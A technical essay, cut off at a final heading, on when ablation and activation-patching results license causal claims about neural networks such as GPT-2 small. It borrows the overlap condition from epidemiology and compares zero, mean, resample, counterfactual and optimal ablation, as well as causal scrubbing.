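# Out-of-support counterfactuals in ablation and patching experiments: when a causal claim about a neural network holds

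## Ablation, patching and the overlap condition

In ablation and activation patching experiments, a researcher overwrites part of a neural network's internal state while it processes an input, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. Researchers treat a large change as evidence that the overwritten part matters for the behaviour in question. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out which algorithms trained networks run.

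The overwriting can put the network into a state that no real input produces, and then it is unclear how much we can learn from the result about how the network normally works. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when some patients never receive a particular treatment, because the records of other patients may be a poor guide to how they would respond to it. The condition that fails in such cases is called positivity, or overlap.

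### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. The model computes these scores in layers, which are stages that run in a fixed order. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model on which researchers have tested many of these methods, has 12 layers. The numbers a layer produces on a particular input are its activations. Activations vary with the input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training.

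At each token position, the network carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. An attention layer takes the current stream x, computes an output y and passes on x + y, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues describe in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The stream is therefore a running sum to which each layer adds its output, and a final matrix turns that sum into logits.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a weight for each earlier position, then uses these weights to add transformed information from those positions to the stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. The layers also contain MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each position separately.

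An experimenter can intervene on any of this by overwriting a value. The site is where the overwrite happens, such as the residual stream at one layer and token or the output of one head. The replacement value is what the experimenter writes there.

### One patching experiment, step by step

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". Two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the natural next word is the other name, here "John". Wang and colleagues built sentences for the task from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. (In their own example John is the giver, so the answer is Mary.) *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies the task to the same model, partly because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

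The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A component that only signals "a name comes next" raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the difference. Because the residual stream is a sum, the components' contributions to the score also roughly add. They warn, however, that if the model starts out strongly favouring the wrong name, any patch that merely damages the model will bring the two logits closer together, and the logit difference will rise as though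 the patch had restored something.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the experiment as three runs of the model. On the Mary and John sentence they go like this:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the sentence above and saves the output of every attention head. The correct answer is John.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the second "Mary" to "John", so that the sentence ends "John gave the apple to", and runs the model again. The correct answer is now Mary.
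3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the corrupted sentence once more, but replaces the output of one head with the output saved from the clean run. Everything downstream of that head then recomputes.

The score throughout is the logit of John minus the logit of Mary. To put the patched run on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda compute

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it brought back the clean behaviour completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run scores +3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −1.4. The patch has moved the score by 2.1 out of a possible 7.0, so this one head restores 30% of the behaviour.

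Repeating step 3 for every head shows roughly which heads matter. Zhang and Nanda did this with 500 prompts and flagged any head whose effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. Scoring by logit difference, they found three of the four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers, which copy the answer to the output. Wang and colleagues needed finer methods to find their full circuit of 26 heads.

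### Noising, denoising and ablation

The experiment above is an example of denoising, in which the researcher patches clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour. In noising, the researcher patches corrupted activations into a clean run to find which activations are necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can lead to different conclusions about the same component, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two toy circuits. Suppose that component C fires only if A and B both fire. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the circuit. Now suppose that C fires if A or B fires. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect, because B still makes C fire. A researcher who only noised components one at a time would conclude that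 neither A nor B matters.

Real networks contain "or" circuits. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the answer to the output, did so instead.

That knockout was an ablation. Ablating a component means replacing its activation, most often with zeros or an average over many inputs, so that it no longer carries information about the input. Ablation is less specific than patching. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations on this prompt encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component hurts the model's performance if the model relies on that component for any of this information. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any effect must be related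 to the landmark.

### Swapping a direction instead of a component

A concept may correspond to a direction in activation space that spans many neurons, rather than to a single head or neuron. In that case, overwriting whole components replaces more than the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to search for the right direction.

The starting point is the interchange intervention, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose to treat as another name for an activation patch. The network runs on a base input, and the researcher fixes some internal variable to the value it would have had on a source input. DAS does this for a subspace only. Let b be the activation vector on the base input and s the vector on the source input, and let the columns of U be the directions that span the subspace, each of length one and perpendicular to the others.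 The new vector is

h = b + UUᵀ(s − b)

The patch takes the difference between source and base, keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base. The columns of U come from a larger matrix that rotates the whole activation space, and DAS trains this rotation.

The training target is a hypothesis about the network's algorithm. For IOI, a researcher could propose that the network stores whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the name in the other position. Take the Mary and John sentence as the base and "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave the apple to" as the source. The repeated name is the first one in the base and the second in the source. If the researcher carries "second" over into the base, the hypothesised algorithm outputs Mary. DAS adjusts the rotation until the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's output as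 often as possible. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree. If they agree on 870 swaps out of 1,000 (again an invented figure), the accuracy is 87%.

As a constructed example of such a swap, let b be (3, 1) and s be (1, 5), and suppose that training has settled on the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Along that direction, b has a component of 2.6 and s has a component of 4.6, so the swap shifts b by 2.0 along it and produces (4.2, 2.6). The first coordinate is now 4.2, which is larger than its value in either run (3 in b and 1 in s).

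### The overlap condition

Stroke treatment is a clear example of the epidemiologists' problem. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, note that patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are generally not eligible for thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves blood clots. If doctors follow this rule, a registry of their patients has no treated patients beyond that limit. An analyst could still fit a regression to the whole registry and estimate an effect at hour 30, which Churilov and colleagues call "extrapolating into emptiness". The estimate would come from the shape of a curve fitted to patients who arrived earlier, because nobody in the data received the drug at hour 30.

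The overlap condition rules such cases out. Write A for the treatment and C for the context, meaning the patient characteristics that the analysis has to hold constant. Then

P(A = a | C = c) > 0

must hold for every treatment value a in the comparison and every context c that occurs in the population of interest. The groups can be very unequal in size. The probability just cannot be zero.

Violations can be deterministic or random. The standard reference for this distinction is a 2010 paper by the epidemiologists Westreich and Cole, which Churilov and colleagues draw on. A violation is deterministic if patients in some context cannot receive the treatment, as with the 24-hour rule. It is random if they could have received it but, by chance, nobody in the data did. For example, a study might include patients younger than 70 and older than 73 who had a clot removed surgically, but none between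 those ages. More data would probably fill that gap, but more data collected under the 24-hour rule would never include a patient treated at hour 30.

Some deterministic violations leave the effect undefined, but others do not. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, give the example of a person born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy. The effect of the operation on that person is undefined. By contrast, a doctor could break the rule and give the drug to the stroke patient at hour 30, and there would be an outcome. An overwrite inside a network is like giving the drug against the rule.

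These authors wrote about people, so carrying the condition over to networks is an analogy, and it needs some care. The replacement value plays the part of the treatment, and the state of the rest of the network plays the part of the context. A natural state is one that the unmodified network reaches on some input from a stated reference distribution, for example all IOI sentences from a set of templates. An intervened state is what exists after the overwrite. The support is the set of states that occur with positive probability under the reference distribution. (Activations are continuous, so in practice one has to ask about small regions of values and not about exact ones.)

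In the patching experiment above, one head's output comes from a sentence in which Mary is the giver, while everything the head reads comes from a sentence in which John is the giver. Each occurs naturally on its own, but strictly speaking the combination cannot, because a head computes exactly one output from given inputs. If the context c includes everything the head reads, every other output has probability zero, and any patch that changes the output is a deterministic violation of overlap. If c specifies only that the sentence comes from this template, the patched value is common. A researcher who reports good overlap therefore has to state what c includes.

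### What full control of a network provides

Positivity is one of three assumptions that causal inference from observational data usually needs. *Causal inference concepts applied to three observational studies* lists it beside exchangeability and consistency. An experimenter on a network is far better placed than an epidemiologist. Geiger and colleagues stress that one can measure and manipulate every variable in a deep learning model exactly. By analogy with the medical case, this secures the three assumptions to different degrees:

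- **Exchangeability** (the treated and untreated groups would have fared alike under the same treatment) comes free, because the experimenter can run the very same input with and without the overwrite.
- **Consistency** (the outcome observed under a treatment is the one that assigning the treatment would bring about) comes free for the exact overwrite, but not for a loose description such as "removing the name", which many different overwrites fit.
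- **Positivity** comes free only in the sense that the experimenter can write any value at any site; the unmodified network may still never reach the resulting state, and whether that matters depends on the claim.

People who build and use these tools know about the last point. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers by human preference, describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction and warns that patching can be too. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation partly because it tends to keep the model closer to its usual states. This advice helps experimenters choose a method, but they also need to know when a result obtained in a state that real inputs may never produce supports a claim about how the network works on real inputs.

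## State the claim before running the experiment

One objection to applying the overlap condition to networks is that no outcome is missing. An epidemiologist cannot look up the outcome of a stroke treatment that no patient received, but an experimenter can run a network from any intervened state and read off the exact output. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) describes networks as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input becomes an output. Mueller also calls an activation counterfactual if the component would not naturally take it on the given input. By that definition, every counterfactual intervention departs from what the network would have done, so a rule against all such departures would forbid the method.

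### Which claims need overlap

The objection is right about response claims, which concern what the network outputs when set to a given state, natural or not. Write f(x) for the output on input x, and f(x; s ← v) for the output when the experimenter writes the value v at site s. A typical response claim gives the average of

f(x; s ← v) − f(x)

over a set of prompts. The experimenter can compute every term. The average may still mislead if the prompts are few or unlike the ones that matter, but that is an ordinary sampling problem and has nothing to do with overlap at the site.

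A natural-mechanism claim concerns how the network computes its output on real inputs without intervention. The experiment measures outputs for intervened states, so applying the result to the claim requires the further premise that the layers after the site process intervened states in the same way as natural ones. With good overlap, this premise is easy to defend because the intervened states are among those the claim covers. Without overlap, the researcher has to argue for the premise or test it.

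A constructed network shows how the two claims come apart. Two units, a and b, hold the same number on every real input, somewhere between 1 and 5, and the output is

y = a + 10 · max(0, |a − b| − 1)

On real inputs the second term is zero and the output equals a. If we set a to zero on an input where a = b = 4, the output jumps from 4 to 30. The response claim "Zeroing a on this input raises the output by 26" is therefore true, but the natural-mechanism claim "On real inputs, a holds the output down" is false, because the output rises and falls with a on those inputs. The jump came through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output under an intervention.

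Leaving the support can still be informative. If a is set to 3 instead, with b still at 4, no real input produces this pair either, but the output falls to 3. This correctly indicates that the network uses a and ignores b on real inputs. An experiment limited to natural states could not have shown this, because a and b are always equal there.

### What common claims require

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares what interpretability experiments establish with what researchers tend to say about them. Its cases help sort three common claims.

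"This direction can control the behaviour" is a response claim. The usual evidence is steering, in which the experimenter adds different multiples of a vector to the activations and observes how the output changes. Joshi and colleagues accept this as evidence of a control handle. Someone who only wants a model to refuse certain requests need not care whether the steered states occur naturally, as long as the tests cover the prompts and steering strengths they will use. Saying that the model "represents honesty" along the vector is a different claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that the vector may mix several concepts or work through shortcuts that are not part of the model's natural computation.

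"This head is necessary" can mean that the behaviour fails on these prompts when a particular value replaces the head's output, which is a response claim. It can also mean that, on real inputs, the behaviour depends on the head's output. A failure after ablation is weak evidence for this second reading if the replacement value might have disrupted later layers in an unrelated way. If the behaviour survives ablation, that is weak evidence against it, because the head may belong to an "or" circuit, a case Mueller calls overdetermination.

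Joshi and colleagues class necessity on a single prompt as a counterfactual claim, and they consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the overwrite is specified, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with the head zeroed and look at the output. It is harder to decide which overwrite should count as the head's absence.

"The model uses this variable" is a natural-mechanism claim, the kind that needs the most support. High interchange intervention accuracy supports it only together with the premise about later layers and some reason to think that a different variable or subspace would not have done equally well. Finding a circuit sufficient for a behaviour shows that at least one such circuit exists, but Joshi and colleagues warn against calling it "the circuit", since others may produce the same outputs. Decoding the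 variable from the activations with a classifier adds little support, because later layers may not use the information the classifier finds.

Claims about chains of components need a separate check. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a researcher may show that head A affects head B and that head B affects the output, and still not know whether A affects the output.

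### Harm depends on the claim

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write that whether an unrealistic state does any harm is "inherently claim dependent", which is the general principle behind this sorting. They note that causal interventions assume the resulting states are realistic for the model, and that researchers often leave this assumption untested. They mention patching experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

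Their simplest case is a matrix multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer computes Wh with W = (1, −1) and h = (2, 1), which gives 2 − 1 = 1. An intervention adds (3, 3) to h, so the layer now computes 5 − 4 = 1. The result is unchanged because (3, 3) lies in the null-space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. The intervention is therefore harmless to any claim about the result of the multiplication, however far it moves h from its natural values. It does affect a claim about how much the first coordinate contributes, because that contribution has gone from 2 to 5. Similarly, a change that leaves a network's final output alone may still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

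Grant and colleagues describe another case in which later layers respond only to the sign of one coordinate, while that coordinate's size varies with some other variable. Swapping in a value of the same sign from a different input creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change. They consider this harmless to a claim about which directions affect the behaviour.

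They also argue that nobody can compile a complete list of harmless departures, because the list changes whenever a researcher relaxes a claim to allow a departure it used to exclude. Sometimes the experiment requires an unnatural state. For example, to test the claim that a direction has no effect on behaviour, a researcher has to push the activations along it.

Grant and colleagues say they have no principled method for deciding whether a departure from natural states harms a given claim, but they expect that large enough sets of test interventions will satisfy many practical projects. That seems right for response claims, because the tests only have to cover the conditions of use. For natural-mechanism claims, adding more swaps of the same unnatural kind makes the average more precise but doesn't bring the states closer to natural ones.

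### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain ordinary prediction models have had a similar argument about how to measure each input feature's contribution to a prediction. One popular measure, the Shapley value, is the average change in output when a feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Computing it requires an output for cases in which some features are still missing. The conditional method averages the model's output over cases that match on the known features. The interventional method fills in the missing features with values drawn from the whole data set, without regard to the known ones, so it breaks the correlations between the two.

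Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the dependencies between features. Their example is the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, with two binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time. The average output is 1/2. For the input (1, 1), the conditional method raises the expected output to 1 once x₂ is known, because x₁ must then also be 1. So x₂ contributes 1/2 if it is added first and 0 if it is added after x₁. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1/4, although the function doesn't depend on x₂. The interventional method gives x₂ a value of 0 and x₁ the full 1/2.

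They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world, so answering a question about the algorithm requires setting its inputs. The method has to evaluate f at points that never occur, such as (0, 1), but f is defined there.

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue against permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across all cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. In a model that includes both gender and pregnancy, the shuffled data contain pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome equal to x₁ plus noise, along with a feature x₂ that has no influence on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They then trained random forests, which average many decision trees, on 200 points at a time. Near the data, the predictions depended on x₁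 but not x₂. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, they varied with both. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners, so x₂ looked important.

Hooker and Mentch found a related distortion with ten features and 2,000 observations. Forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features as more important than three others with the same true coefficient, and often more important than one with a larger coefficient. Linear models ranked all of them correctly because a linear model follows the same linear function in regions without data as it does near the data. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 small neural networks and found that their predictions differed from one another much more farther from the data.

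The dispute continues. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) want to restrict the shuffling so that new points stay within the region covered by the original data. They also cite a result that favours unrestricted shuffling: the unrestricted index is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the feature. A restricted index does not guarantee this. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, x₂ determines x₁, so a restricted shuffle could never change x₁, and x₁ would score zero even though the function depends only on x₁.

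Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the interventional and conditional methods are each right for different applications. Someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a model on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by both methods, and set the top features to their average values in turn. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. For this case, they simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. Interventional rankings did about as well with a type of model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. The two methods agree whenever the features are independent.

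Mechanistic interpretability looks like the loan case, since the model is the object of study. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and mechanism discovery, which seems right for response claims. A natural-mechanism claim is more demanding than either side's question, because it has to be true to the model and also true of the states the model occupies on real data. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the point (0, 1) is informative because f follows the same rule there as everywhere else, whereas a forest follows a different rule in a corner with no data. Researchers who patch a network usually don't know in advance which of these situations they are in.

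### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether authors state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect establishes a causal claim. They list three for activation patching: the circuit must account for all the causal pathways, the metric must reflect the property of interest, and the patch must not activate dormant parallel circuits. Of these, poor overlap threatens the last, which they call pathway exclusivity.

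One coder read ten papers, which Lin and Liu had chosen deliberately to span several methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Two people then coded 30 papers and again recorded no such section. This larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, and an abstract would seldom mention such a section. The coders agreed in only 57% of cases about how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers lack clear statements of their assumptions. It could equally mean that the coding rules were vague or that abstracts contain too little information to judge. The audit supports only the modest conclusion that, in ten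 well-known papers, a reader who wants the assumptions has to piece them together.

Joshi and colleagues instead checked how papers word their claims. They sort evidence by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Ablation and patching provide evidence on the middle rung, which supports claims about how an edit changes a metric on average over a set of prompts. In ratings by a language model with human oversight, 53.5% of 186 claims from 50 papers could be read as claiming more than the method supports.

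That figure depends heavily on the rater and the rules. When seven language models repeated the ratings, their figures ran from 34% to 66%. The rules put "encodes" on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts it on the lowest. They say that the figure measures the risk of misreading and does not show that the findings are wrong. Still, if specialists can't agree on what an author claims by writing "encodes", authors would do better to spell out the claim.

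### A claim statement

The checklist from Joshi and colleagues covers the estimand (the exact quantity the experiment measures), the alternatives that remain open, the robustness checks and the scope. Lin and Liu ask authors to number their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Neither list includes a reference distribution or the premise that links intervened states to natural ones, and a patching experiment needs both. It helps to write all of this down before the first run, because it is easy to find a claim that fits a large effect once you have seen it.

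The statement below is for an imagined experiment on one attention head in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On IOI sentences, later layers use this head's output to identify the repeated name. |
| Type | Natural-mechanism claim |
| Reference distribution | Sentences from the 15 IOI templates, with random names, places and objects |
| Site | The head's output at the last token |
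| Replacement value | The head's output on the same sentence with the other person as the giver |
| Estimand | Average logit difference in the patched run minus that in the clean run, over the reference distribution |
| What the context includes | The template, but not everything that the head reads |
| Linking premise | Later layers treat the new output as they would in the sentence it came from. |
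| Evidence against the premise | The effect runs through units that stay inactive on every unpatched IOI sentence. |
| Alternatives still open | The head passes on where the repeated name first appeared, and not which name it is; other heads carry the same information. |
| Robustness checks | New names, held-out templates, a second replacement value |
| Scope | GPT-2 small on these templates |
| Claim if the premise fails | On these sentences, this patch changes the logit difference by the estimated amount. |

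## Choose the replacement value

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and other language models, has no null value for a component's output (*Through the Looking Glass*, 2026), so every ablation replaces that output with another value. Inserting the new value can produce an effect by itself.

Suppose, as a constructed illustration, that a feature h is always +1 or −1, each on half of all inputs, and that a later unit computes

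u = max(0, 1 − 2|h|)

On every real input, h is +1 or −1, so the unit outputs 0. The mean of h is 0, and setting h to 0 raises the unit's output to 1. A researcher who replaced h with its mean might conclude that the unit responds to what h encodes, although natural variation in h never changes the unit's output. Replacing h with its value from another input would keep the output at 0, because that value would also be +1 or −1.

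### Six replacement values

Here h(x) is the activation at the site on input x, X′ is an unrelated input drawn at random from the reference distribution, and π(x) is a prompt written to match x in all but one respect. For the last column of the table, we assume a context that includes the rest of the current prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Removes | Inserts | Natural alone? | Natural in context? |
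|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The average level and all variation | The number zero | Seldom | Seldom |
| Mean | E[h(X′)] | Variation between inputs | An average that may occur on no input | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Resample | h(X′) | The link to the current input | Information about another input | Yes | Often not |
| Gaussian noise | h(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²) | Some information, depending on σ | A random disturbance | Roughly, if σ is small | Roughly, if σ is small |
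| Counterfactual prompt | h(π(x)) | What differs between x and π(x) | The matching information from π(x) | Yes | More often than a random input's value |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | Variation between inputs | Whatever a* conveys to later layers | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

**Zero ablation** removes both a component's average activation and the deviation from that average, though only the deviation varies with the input. If later layers rely on the average as a fixed offset, zeroing the component will damage the model even if the component carries no information about the prompt. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed roughly 5 to 10 heads at a time in two reasoning models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing a set of heads from a circuit for trivia questions cut the score on a mathematics competition from 30 to 0, and scores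 on three other benchmarks also fell to 0. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the trivia heads raised the competition score from 40 to 50. A collapse to 0 might mean that the model needs information from the heads for mathematics, or only that its later layers fail when the heads output zeros.

Zero is a more sensible replacement value for a network trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that such a network has learned to treat zero as a sign that a component carries no information. Retraining an existing model with dropout would not help much, because it would produce a different model and encourage components to duplicate one another's functions.

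**Mean ablation** replaces an activation with its average across prompts, which removes its deviation from that average. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each token position, but this can fail when prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the "mean" there is that prompt's own activation, which identifies that prompt. Li and Janson avoided this by computing one mean over the later positions.

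**Resample ablation** always writes a value that occurs naturally, but it can combine that value with others it never occurs with. In the earlier constructed network, units a and b are always equal and the output is a + 10 · max(0, |a − b| − 1). If both are 4 and a is replaced with 1, its value on another input, the two units hold a pair of values that never occurs naturally, and the output becomes 21.

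**Gaussian noise** leaves some of the original information in place. Both the amount left and the chance of an unnatural effect depend on the noise's standard deviation, σ. In the example with h equal to +1 or −1, noise with σ = 0.1 almost never switches on the later unit, while noise with σ = 1 does so about 24% of the time. Studies of factual recall often add noise to the tokens that name the subject, but replacing those tokens can give different results.

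**Counterfactual ablation** is the most selective of the six, because the experimenter decides what differs between the two prompts. That decision also determines what the experiment measures. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) give the example of an IOI counterfactual that replaces a name with a random one, which makes the task choosing the correct name over a random name rather than producing the correct name. The method also needs a suitable π(x) for every prompt, and for broad behaviours there may be no obvious way to write one.

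Means, resampled values and optimal constants all depend on the reference distribution, so the measured effect of an ablation does too. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The effect of an ablation on the kind of string used in training was only weakly correlated with its effect on a new kind.

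### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson start from a specific question: how well could the model have done on a task without this component? They measure the damage by the ablation loss gap,

Δ = E[L(f(X; s ← A), f(X))]

where A is the replacement value, f(X) is the original output, and L is a loss that compares the two outputs. For language models they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

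The damage from replacing an activation can be divided into two parts. **Deletion** is the loss of information that the original activation carried about the input. **Spoofing** is the effect of false information in the replacement value. A spoofed model may treat the input as though it were a different one, or it may receive contradictory signals and behave in a way it doesn't on any training input.

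In their two-input example, a classifier gives probability 1 to the first label on input x and probability 1 to the second label on x′, and it relies entirely on one component to distinguish the inputs. If the model lost the component's information and responded reasonably, it would give each label a probability of 0.5, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from its original output. If the experimenter instead patches in the activation from x′, the model gives the wrong label probability 1 and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions delete the same information, but the patch also inserts false information that the input is x′.

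This example also shows that spoofing can occur without leaving the support. The patched activation is natural, and so is the resulting state if nothing else in the network distinguishes the inputs. Conversely, an unnatural value causes no spoofing if later layers treat it exactly like the original. Li and Janson prefer their distinction to the usual worry about out-of-distribution states partly because the neurons in a layer nearly determine one another's values, so almost any internal intervention produces a combination that never occurs naturally.

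### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value A is statistically independent of the input X. Zero, mean and resample ablation are total. Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are partial, because the replacement still depends on the input. Optimal ablation writes the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[L(f(X; s ← a), f(X))]

and the proof that no total ablation has a smaller gap is short:

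1. Let g(a) be the average loss over inputs when the experimenter always writes the constant a. By definition, a* makes g as small as possible.
2. Take any total ablation, with a replacement A that may be random. Because A is independent of X, learning that A equals a reveals nothing about the input, so the average loss in those cases is g(a).
3. The gap for the whole ablation is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible values of A.
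4. An average cannot be smaller than the smallest value it includes, and no value of g is below g(a*). The gap is therefore at least g(a*), which is the optimal gap.

Step 2 fails for a partial ablation, whose replacement still carries information about the input and may therefore give a smaller gap. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent. Gradient descent may not reach the best constant, and the measured gap is then too large. The mean is already the best constant if the loss is squared error and the later computation is linear in the activation, with coefficients independent of the activation.

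In 2024, Li and Janson compared the methods on the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero gap, 33.0% of the mean gap and 17.7% of the resample gap. When they ranked the components by importance under each method, the optimal ranking correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for mean and 0.828 for resample ablation.

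Li and Janson attribute the whole excess over the optimal gap to spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. That follows from their definitions, but it does not mean that most of the resample gap comes from unnatural states, because a resampled activation can also do damage by clearly representing the wrong person in a form that later layers process as usual. The correlation of 0.907 is reassuring only to the extent that counterfactual ablation is a good standard.

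The optimal constant isn't necessarily a natural value either. Li and Janson restricted each head's constant to directions the head can write to, because an unrestricted constant could have added a vector that the head can't produce. But a head may be able to produce many vectors that it never produces on real inputs.

Suppose the output is h + u, where h is the feature that is always +1 or −1 and u is a unit that outputs 0 on every real input, and the loss is squared error. Replacing h with its mean, 0, gives an output of 1 and an average loss of 2, the same average loss as resampling. The optimal constant is −1/3, which makes u output 1/3, so the sum is 0 and the loss is 1. But h never takes the value −1/3, and this constant achieves its lower loss by activating u, which is silent on every real input.

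A small change to the network can reduce the measured importance of h to 0. Let b be a copy of h, and let the output be h + b · u. On real inputs u is 0, so the whole output comes from h. If the experimenter overwrites h with 0, u becomes 1 and the output becomes b, which is always the right answer. The gap under optimal ablation is therefore 0. The network can do without h, but it does use h on real inputs. Resampling h gives a loss of 2, which reveals this dependence.

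### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extends resampling from single components to a hypothesis about a whole network. It argues that the right replacement depends on what "this module doesn't matter" means. If the claim means that the model never uses the module's output, an experimenter could replace that output with enormous numbers. Researchers usually make the weaker claim that the module's activations carry no information relevant to the task, though the model may still need them to look normal. Resampling fits this weaker claim because it preserves the usual distribution of activations and breaks their connection to the current input.

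In Redwood Research's example, the inputs are lists of numbers. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, activation B represents whether the second is, and activation D represents whether at least one of them is. Under the hypothesis, the third number and another activation, C, are irrelevant. Both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) start with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, the experimenter can compute A from either input without affecting the model's performance.

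The algorithm makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis allows:

1. Draw a reference input at random and work backwards from the output.
2. For each activation in the hypothesis, draw a random input that agrees with the current reference on the hypothesised value (such as "first number greater than 3"). Use it as the reference for everything further upstream.
3. For anything that feeds into the activation but is supposed to be irrelevant, use values from an unrelated random input. All the irrelevant values that feed into the same activation come from the same input.
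4. Recompute the activations from these ingredients, repeat for many reference inputs, and compare the average loss with the original model's.

Each value taken from an unrelated input is natural, and so is the combination of irrelevant values that feed into one activation. The method deliberately breaks up other combinations. In the example, the network may compute A from the first number of one input and the second and third numbers of another, then combine A with a B from elsewhere.

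A rise in loss counts against the hypothesis, which implied that these swaps were harmless, but it doesn't identify the mistake. The hypothesis may leave out information that the model uses. Or it may have the information right but overlook a part of the network that reacts when two normally matching activations disagree, like the second term in the network with a and b. An unchanged loss isn't conclusive either. Redwood Research says the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

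### When the choice changes the result

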